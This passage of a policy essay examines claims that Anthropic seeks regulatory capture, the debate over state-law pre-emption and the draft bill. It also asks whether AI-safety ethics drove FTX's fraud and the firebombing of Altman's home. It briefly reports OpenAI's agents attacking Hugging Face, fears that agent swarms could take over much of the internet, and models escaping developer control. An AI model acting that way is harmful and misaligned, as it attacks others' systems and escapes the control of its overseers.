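OpenAI and Meta both fought SB 1047, though they should have wanted it if these laws protected big companies from small ones. OpenAI said only after SB 53 had passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. When Newsom signed SB 53, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz conceded that parts of it took account of start-ups' needs, but said it could still entrench the biggest companies.

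Anthropic's record on SB 1047 fits the capture theory poorly, but it doesn't reflect well on the company either. Lansing (2026) says in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed the bill and later endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. More exactly, Anthropic offered in July 2024 to support SB 1047 if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop a planned new agency and to stop the state from penalising a developer before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

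Anthropic was therefore lukewarm about the stricter bill and enthusiastic about the milder one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. He thought laws should first require companies to disclose what they were doing. This argument is reasonable, but it also favored the rules that would cost Anthropic least.

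He also says that Anthropic helped to pass the RAISE Act. He leaves out that in June 2025 his co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill as too broad and worried that its fines could threaten smaller companies. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, replied that it didn't apply to them. Even if Clark was mistaken, a company trying to crush start-ups would have had no reason to raise that objection.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

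Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, provides another test of the capture theory. A large company that wanted to burden its small rivals should like having a different law in every state, because it can afford lawyers in all 50. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the trade group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses.

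At first, Anthropic behaved as the theory predicts. In 2025 Amodei called the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "too blunt", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. In June 2026 the company urged Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

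In October, Politico published the bill Anthropic had been showing lawmakers. It would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law firm Baker Botts notes in its summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed caused that much harm.

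Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but the draft didn't mention the harm of leaving it available. Evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by the company they were evaluating. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

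In June, Amodei had compared AI models to aircraft and said the government should block those that didn't meet high safety standards. The draft made blocking a model much harder than his essay suggested. Such weak rules would do little to keep out start-ups, since they cost every company little to follow. The draft better fits the older idea of regulatory capture, in which the regulated company gets an inspector who won't cause it much trouble.

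Anthropic had another reason to want a weak regulator. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company, and a hostile administration with broad power to block models could use it against a company it disliked. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Bullock making this point in partial defence of Anthropic. Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. Mowshowitz was harsher, and thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce rules against everyone.

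Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft bill turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative text and didn't include everything it wanted. He promised to narrow the pre-emption clause and look again at the thresholds, which came from California law. He also noted that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz agrees that this provision was a big improvement on earlier bills.

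The following month, Amodei wrote that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He added that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits (both passages quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The second point partly answers Townhall, which had pointed out that his September essay didn't mention liability, a cost that grows with a company's products and would be large for Anthropic.

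By then Democrats had also won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, proposed changing it so that stronger state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A company that wanted influence in the next Congress had good reason to move toward her position.

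### Baker's story and Amodei's reply

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei had said that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called the idea "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief communications officer, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't denied it himself. The story is second-hand and its only sources are unnamed, so it shouldn't count for much either way.

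According to Kahn, Amodei wrote that AI naturally concentrates economic power because the most powerful models need so much computing, but that this was very different from predicting that only one company would survive. Amodei also said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. The thresholds largely support his claim about smaller companies, but his claim about slowing the leaders is weaker, since neither SB 53 nor the draft bill would have slowed them much.

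Sacks answered with his "DMV for AI" complaint and added that frontier AI was too powerful to centralise. Kahn replied that a sandwich shop in San Francisco must follow more rules than an AI company does under federal law, and the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about an industry in which a company could fall behind after a few months' delay.

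### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was doing more of the work of building new AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, that they then coordinate with one another on safety standards and speed, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that this step lets outsiders monitor the company without slowing it down, and that slowing down depends on other companies and governments.

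The second step needed government help because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If the leading companies all agree to improve their products more slowly, each can spend less on training without losing customers to the others. This is how a cartel works, and Sacks used the word: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Amodei writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase critics can use.

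Anthropic had a large advantage to preserve. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who is no ally of the tech right, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race, had just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* confirms that Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its stock filing when the essay appeared.

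A slowdown could also have hurt Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* points out that slower development would reduce the billions Anthropic spends on training but give rivals a chance to catch up. The company would gain only if nearly every serious competitor slowed down too. Amodei asked for that, but so would anyone worried about safety, since a pause by one company wouldn't make the others' models safer. The proposal is therefore consistent with either motive.

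The choice of evaluators raises a similar problem. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that METR, which Amodei named as an example of an evaluator, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky used to lead. It adds that Anthropic later agreed to pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture would be free of the movement's influence but could lose about $200 million a year if it displeased Anthropic. Government inspectors paid from a levy on the whole industry would avoid both conflicts.

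### Whether the warnings follow the money

The essay came before the stock offering, which looks suspicious, but it also came two months after the Hugging Face attack and four days after Coxon resigned. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions ranging from calling it a marketing ploy to calling for a complete halt. A warning might help sell shares by making the product sound powerful, but it might also frighten investors, who have to consider what a slowdown would do to revenue.

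Amodei worked on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. In July 2023, when the company was small, he asked the Senate for testing and auditing of AI models. In 2024 and 2025, as sales grew quickly, he mostly asked for disclosure. His most drastic proposal came in September 2026, when Anthropic was profitable. According to Townhall, the company lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025. If a shortage of money had driven his warnings, he should have made his strongest demands in those years. A defender of Sacks could reply that a company about to go public has more to protect than one that is losing money.

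### Open models

The rules Anthropic wants would most plausibly hurt open models. Anthropic keeps its own models closed and sells access to them. According to Townhall, the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Wilcox argues that open models are Anthropic's "worst nightmare" because customers can use them without paying Anthropic. The conservative radio host Erickson similarly said on his show that Anthropic wants Washington to freeze competition before Meta's open models catch up.

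The general point is good, although Meta is an odd example of an underdog, since it made more than $60 billion in profit last year. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so a regulator would have to be stricter beforehand, and even identical rules could weigh more heavily on open developers. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, but that doesn't resolve the hard question of how much room to leave.

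American law also can't stop developers in China from publishing open models. A slowdown that covered only American companies would help those rivals, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to support limits on chip exports, in addition to its stated security reasons. Export limits may be the policy that helps Anthropic most against competitors, but the tech right usually complains about start-ups.

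### The broken promise and the safety critics

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. It had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Under the new version, it must pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. Wilcox treats such changes as hypocrisy, and they count against Amodei's claim that Anthropic has "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". They are weaker evidence of regulatory capture, since dropping a promise doesn't burden any competitor. They fit a simpler explanation, that Anthropic won't accept a large disadvantage unless others must accept it too.

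The company has sometimes accepted a cost alone, as it did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

Safety advocates' anger also counts against the idea that Anthropic and the movement run a single campaign. Nathan Calvin, whose group had worked alongside Anthropic for SB 53, said the leaked draft made him "viscerally angry". The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". The attacks came within days, and Anthropic gave way on part of the bill. In Yandle's terms, the Baptists objected to what the bootlegger had put in the bill. But the episode also shows that Anthropic's commercial interests can lead it to take positions these allies oppose.

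### How sincerity and advantage fit together

Sacks told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thought frontier AI would end humanity. He said Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside". Anthropic answers, as its safety-minded recruits usually do, that other companies will build powerful AI anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, for example when recruits tell rival firms that they chose Anthropic because of its safety work.

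Anthropic's employees can sincerely support safety rules and still profit from them. If Anthropic's success makes AI safer, then whatever helps the company, including more revenue and a bigger lead, seems to help humanity. Employees can end up favouring rules that suit the company because they examine convenient arguments less carefully than inconvenient ones. Hiring can have the same effect, since people who find the company's strategy unconvincing are less likely to apply or stay.

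Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and says that Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly. He promises that the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice if that is true.

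## Whether the movement's ethics leads to fraud or violence

Some critics worry more about what the movement's sincere believers might do than about who profits from it. On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* responded that people who think AI will end civilisation have an ideology "with no logical ceiling on justified action". After FTX collapsed in 2022, critics had similarly argued that Bankman-Fried learned from his philosophy that he could steal for the greater good.

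### The argument from consequences

The argument has three premises: advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it, the right act is always the one with the best expected results, and some crime would lower the risk. If all three are true, the crime is permissible and may even be a duty. Dossier asks what believers will do if democracy proves too slow.

Arithmetic seems to support the conclusion. About 8 billion people are alive, so if killing one person lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8 billion, it would save more than one life on average. Counting future people makes the required reduction far smaller. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

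The argument that the movement's ethics leads to fraud or violence depends on two claims, that only results matter and that a crime would in fact help. The fear of extinction matters less to it than critics suggest. A person who is certain that AI will kill everyone can still think murder is wrong. If only results count, defrauding investors to buy bed nets could seem justified even to someone with no fear of AI.

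In the effective altruism movement's 2019 survey, about 80% of respondents favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Critics are therefore right to ask what stops a consequentialist from committing a crime they expect to do more good than harm.

The claim that a crime would help is much weaker. Suppose a crime would either lower the risk of extinction by some amount or raise it by the same amount, perhaps by discrediting everyone who warns about AI. The crime then helps on average only if it is more than 50% likely to lower the risk. That threshold is the same whether 8 billion lives are at stake or 10^16, because higher stakes increase the potential harm and benefit equally.

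### Replies to the argument

Leading effective altruists and rationalists rejected this reasoning before FTX collapsed. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, MacAskill wrote that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would bring about the best outcome. Ord warned in *The Precipice* (2020) that people feel licensed to do whatever it takes when the stakes are high and others are slow to act, and that "a single person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause".

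A person can accept Singer's argument for giving and still accept a moral limit on harming others. In Singer's example, a passer-by ruins his own clothes to save a drowning child. Agreeing that he should do this doesn't commit anyone to thinking he may rob a bystander to replace them.

Consequentialists can also support firm rules. If banks took their customers' money whenever they thought it would do more good elsewhere, nobody would deposit any, so a rule against theft does more good than deciding each case separately. But a person who follows a rule only for its results will be tempted to break it when the results of doing so look good enough.

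Yudkowsky tried to answer that temptation in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that evolution has made people good at convincing themselves that they should break rules and take power for everyone's benefit. He therefore thought that someone who reaches that conclusion should suspect the reasoning, even if they can't find the mistake.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom and two colleagues, describes a related problem that affects even well-meaning people. Suppose 100 people can each take a drastic step that would do harm, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A movement of thousands should therefore expect somebody to make such a mistake, and it needs rules that apply even to members who feel sure they are right.

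After the attack on Altman's house, Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argued that violence would fail anyway. It says that no executive, researcher or company is essential to the AI race, because if one stopped, others would buy the same chips and continue. Shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, just slightly later. Yudkowsky argues that only a ban that applied everywhere could work, and that terrorism would make the public and politicians less willing to support one.

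The evidence about public opinion is less clear than Yudkowsky suggests. A reader's comment under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Stories about nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while stories about violent protest lowered it slightly, an effect that could easily have been due to chance. Another reader objected that such experiments don't capture the effects of intimidation, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. Reading a news story is also very different from living through a campaign of attacks.

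Arguing that violence fails also leaves open what a believer should do if it would succeed. Some readers were uneasy that the essay spent so long on whether terrorism works. When people asked Yudkowsky on Twitter whether he would approve of terrorism if it worked, he said no and linked to his 2008 essay. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, rejects violence as both immoral and ineffective. PauseAI gives the moral objection more weight in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, which says that the attacks contradict its aims "but more to the point, they are morally wrong".

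### Bankman-Fried's ethics

FTX is the critics' strongest example, because its founder said he accepted the premise that most effective altruists accept only with qualifications. As a student in 2012, Bankman-Fried described himself on his blog as an act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by how much happiness it produces. That year MacAskill suggested over lunch that he try "earning to give", which is taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. Bankman-Fried went to the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his salary. After working briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, he started the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 with help from other effective altruists. He started FTX in 2019.

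In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. FTX had secretly let Alameda use billions of dollars of customers' deposits, which paid for investments, loan repayments, property and political donations. Judge Lewis Kaplan put the customers' losses at $8 billion and sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into utilitarianism. She said he thought the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. She was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but his own public statements support her account.

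In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. With some caveats, he said he would take the bet and keep playing double or nothing. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, but the chance that anyone is still alive is 0.51^10, or roughly 0.12%.

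There is also evidence that Sam Bankman-Fried's philosophy was partly for show. Days after FTX collapsed, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in a private exchange whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front. He replied that this was not all of it, but it was "a lot". FTX had also bought more than $200 million of property in the Bahamas, which seems inconsistent with trying to maximise the world's happiness.

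Bernard Madoff ran a huge fraud for decades without any such moral theory, so greed and overconfidence could explain most of what Bankman-Fried did. But his views can't have been only an excuse, because he wrote about them years before the fraud. They probably made it easier for him to gamble with other people's money. Effective altruism's main writers taught that people should follow rules, so he didn't learn to ignore them from the movement. But it introduced him to a career and some early colleagues, and gave him a reputation for generosity that made people less suspicious.

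### What the leaders knew

In early 2018 several of Alameda's managers confronted Bankman-Fried about his conduct, and about half the staff soon left. *Time* reported in March 2023 that former colleagues had warned prominent effective altruists about him in 2018 and 2019, including MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead. The former colleagues had described him as dishonest and reckless and accused him of inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

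None of the early employees who spoke to *Time* said they had foreseen fraud on this scale, and FTX didn't exist when most of them left. The warnings still gave the movement's leaders good reason to keep their distance from Bankman-Fried. Instead, MacAskill tried in March 2022 to interest Elon Musk in buying Twitter jointly with him. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered "Very much so!"

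By then Bankman-Fried was funding the FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran and MacAskill advised. The fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022. Its staff resigned together as FTX collapsed. Effective Ventures later agreed, in a settlement with the bankruptcy estate, to return about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022.

FTX's bankruptcy estate raised enough money, partly by selling its Anthropic shares, to promise most creditors about 118% of what FTX owed them. But it valued customers' holdings at the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022, so they missed the later rise. Judge Kaplan refused to treat the recovery as an excuse. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a shorter sentence.

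MacAskill and Beckstead left Effective Ventures' boards, and the charity began to split up so that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects would be governed separately. It also hired the law firm Mintz, which found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures published only a summary of the findings. Britain's Charity Commission opened its own inquiry and concluded in 2024 that the British trustees had acted properly to protect the charity's money after the collapse.

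These changes reduce the chance of one donor damaging so many organisations through a single charity. They do less to stop people from promoting a donor after hearing serious complaints about him, as happened before. The movement still depends on a few very rich people, so it needs someone who can investigate a donor without losing their own funding.

### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Spring, Texas, threw the device at Altman's house and set an outside gate on fire. They say that within an hour he went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down. No one was hurt. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports the district attorney's allegation that Moreno-Gama tried to kill Altman and a security guard.

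The authorities say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that warned of "impending extinction" and threatened AI executives. In it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example. According to KRDO, he had also talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

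He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges over an unregistered firearm and the use of explosives. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and said the defendant had campaigned for peaceful measures against AI.

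Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June, San Francisco police were looking for a young woman they thought might be a co-conspirator. She had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, which is weak evidence of a plot.

The latest court record is from 8 July, when Ward said her client had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a trial, but the defence was not asking for it then. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

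### The messages on PauseAI's server

The clearest link between Moreno-Gama and the AI safety community is PauseAI's public online chat server. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined the server about two years before the attack, posted 34 messages, had no role in the group and attended none of its events. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and called AI development "a race to the grave".

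On 3 December 2025, Moreno-Gama wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) quotes this message, which could refer to peaceful or violent action. PauseAI says that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, but that moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. Shapira, a member of the group, recalled on his podcast that Moreno-Gama had written something about taking matters into his own hands and that other members had firmly told him no. Shapira said he didn't remember the exact words.

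PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator also began deleting his messages, which the group says was routine for a ban, but stopped after realising investigators might need them. Nearly all of this account comes from PauseAI, which has an obvious interest in the answer, although investigators can check it against the server's records.

The main AI safety groups condemned the attack at once. *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Some members of the community had already acted on worries about violence. The LessWrong essay *You Can't Trust Violence* describes how its author phoned AI companies in 2025 to warn them about a former leader of the protest group Stop AI, who had disappeared after apparently hinting at violence against OpenAI.

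Dossier blames the same ideology for a shooting outside Altman's house two days later. But Transformer says the two people arrested over it reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. Police released them pending investigation. Violence over AI also has other sources. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts that a few days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note saying "no data centers". Transformer found that AI safety insiders quickly condemned the attack on Altman, while many people outside those circles joked about it or praised it on social media.

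If the allegations are true, fear of extinction probably gave Moreno-Gama his target and much of his motive. Consequentialism's role is less clear. The sentence prosecutors quote from his document is about proving his sincerity and contains no calculation of lives saved. His mental state also matters, because psychosis can turn almost any frightening idea into a reason to act. As with the Zizians, one case can't show how often such beliefs lead to violence.

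### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

Critics often blame Yudkowsky's March 2023 article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, for encouraging violence. He proposed an international ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

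According to Shapira, Andreessen was one of the most prominent people to describe this as a call for violence. It does call for force, but only by states, and nothing in it suggests that private citizens should attack anyone.

Yudkowsky defends the distinction by arguing that lawful force is predictable and avoidable. A government can announce which data centres it will destroy, and their owners can avoid a strike by shutting them down. Nobody can plan around an unknown number of angry individuals. One reader replied that states can also be capricious, and that Parliament's war against Charles I was justified because the king had broken the rules. The objection shows that private force is not always worse than state force, but it doesn't show that firebombing is a sensible way to regulate AI.

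Yudkowsky's claim that the proposed airstrikes would be lawful is weaker. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that treaties generally don't authorise attacks on countries that never signed them unless those countries attack first. The United Nations Charter forbids such an attack except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A strike on a non-signatory's data centre might be illegal and might start a war. The forum post *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* preserves a reply in which Yudkowsky says that people can reasonably argue that his treaty isn't worth the force it would require.

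He also complains that opponents invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. "Bombing" is a fair word for an airstrike, provided that the critic says governments would carry it out. "Nuking" misdescribes the article, but it has some basis in an earlier remark. He had once imagined aloud a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban, and he later withdrew the remark and apologised.

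When asked how many people could die to prevent dangerous AI, he replied in another post, which he deleted, that enough should survive to keep the species going. That answer is better evidence for critics than the *Time* article, because it seems to set almost no limit on the number of deaths he would accept.

### When a speaker is answerable

After the firebombing, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported. American law would rarely hold a speaker responsible for inspiring violence. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of violence only when the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. An article about a future treaty falls far short of that standard.

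Moral responsibility may extend further. *Stochastic terrorism* (Angove, 2024) examines the idea that influential people can inspire strangers to attack a target by demonising it. The philosopher Ben Burgis, quoted in Vogel (2024), says he has never seen anyone apply this idea consistently. People blame harsh language for violence when they dislike the speaker, and excuse equally harsh language from their own side.

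A speaker can't be to blame for a crime just because their words frightened the person who committed it. By that standard, nobody could warn the public about a real danger without risking blame. Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so he would share the blame for the attack on his own home.

A fairer test is whether the speaker urged or excused harm to anyone, whether they discouraged it once they could see that listeners might be tempted, and how carefully they checked any serious accusation they made. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, proposed a special duty to check facts before making accusations that might lead others to attack the accused.

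The *Time* article does not call for private violence, and Yudkowsky had argued 15 years earlier against using evil means for good ends. But he tells readers that everyone will die unless governments act, and he is much more confident of this than most researchers who share his worry. Someone with a large and frightened audience ought to repeat the warning against violence often, and *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* would have been more useful if it had been published before the attack.

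Andreessen's manifesto is less accurate, because "a form of murder" doesn't describe merely delaying a technology. Most people think force is justified to stop a murderer, so a reader who took the phrase literally could reason about a regulator just as Moreno-Gama allegedly reasoned about Altman. In his favour, Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. Nobody is known to have attacked a safety researcher because of the manifesto, but judging speakers by whether an attack follows would make the verdict depend on luck.

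Thiel's lectures and Michael's talk of a death cult don't call for violence either, but both describe opponents as servants of an absolute evil, and Thiel has named individuals as examples. Trump has told a far larger audience that people who warn about AI are "Revolutionaries" for an evil cause. All three men should be as ready as PauseAI to tell their listeners not to hurt anyone.

Dossier condemns violence but argues that a consistent believer has no good reason to stop at writing articles. *You Can't Trust Violence* complains that people who don't fear AI have used the same argument for years to taunt those who do, telling them they would be bombing companies if they meant it. A frightened young man who took the taunt seriously might conclude that he had to prove his sincerity.

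## Why the tech right attacks, and who on the right disagrees

In May 2025 Sacks told his podcast audience that Anthropic was hyping legitimate worries about AI, and said, "I think that there is an agenda here" (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic*, 2026). Readers can ask whether Sacks and the other attackers have an agenda too. Motives matter when people ask for trust on things nobody can check yet, such as how a new regulator would behave, though they don't settle whether those people are right.

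At least five explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different.

| Possible motive | What we would expect if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| Belief in growth and liberty | They held these views before they had money at stake, and they oppose government control of AI whoever is in power. |
| Investments | They attack rules that would hurt their holdings and tolerate rules that wouldn't. |
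| Anger at the Biden years | They compare safety rules with past censorship, even where the rules have nothing to do with speech. |
| A convenient opponent | Politicians lead the attack, close to an election, and dwell on whatever voters will find strange. |
| Rivalry with Anthropic | They attack Anthropic more than other companies that give the same warnings. |

### Belief

Belief best explains the attacks that earn nobody any money. Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist don't help Palantir sell software. His firm, Founders Fund, also co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, so he stands to profit if Anthropic, the tech right's main target, does well. Andreessen called for more building and fewer obstacles in a 2020 essay about the pandemic, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

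Sacks's defence of liberty is less consistent. After the November elections he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department with power to approve every leading model, and that this would end in "a surveillance and censorship state". Yet the Trump administration had already used such power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which says it had about 90 minutes' warning, couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Sacks defended the administration the next day and said the next move was up to Anthropic. He may think an emergency order is less dangerous than a permanent agency. But someone who mainly feared government control of AI would probably have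 objected to the order, or at least to the short notice.

### Investments

Sacks had a lot to gain from light regulation. *The Wall Street Journal* reported, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, that government ethics officials made his venture firm sell some of its AI holdings but let it keep others. The firm still has stakes in many AI start-ups and in SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business.

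The White House also gave Sacks two ethics waivers in 2025. A waiver lets an official work on matters that could affect his own investments if his superiors judge that his remaining interest is too small to sway him. *The New York Times* counted 449 companies with ties to AI among the investments he had kept. That number may exaggerate the conflict, because nearly every software company now claims to use AI. His spokeswoman said that government service had cost him money. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the left-leaning watchdog Revolving Door Project, concludes that he steered AI policy to the industry's benefit. His holdings gave him a reason to do so, but they don't prove that he would have advised Trump differently without them.

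Some of his colleagues had the same suspicion. The *Journal* reports that administration officials privately researched his businesses to see whether he could profit by blocking regulation. Nobody has published what they found.

Andreessen Horowitz raised about $15 billion for new funds in January 2026. It has invested in OpenAI and xAI, as well as in smaller AI companies and the weapons maker Anduril. If safety rules really protected the leading companies from start-ups, the firm would lose on some of its investments and gain on others.

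Palantir's interest is easier to identify. In August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. Palantir's products run on other companies' AI models, and in 2024 it began working with Anthropic to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. A model maker that restricts military use can make Palantir's products less useful to its biggest customer. That interest is consistent with Sankar's complaint that a few people want to restrain everybody else. But he joined the Army Reserve in 2025, which suggests that commercial interest isn't his only reason for talking about national duty.

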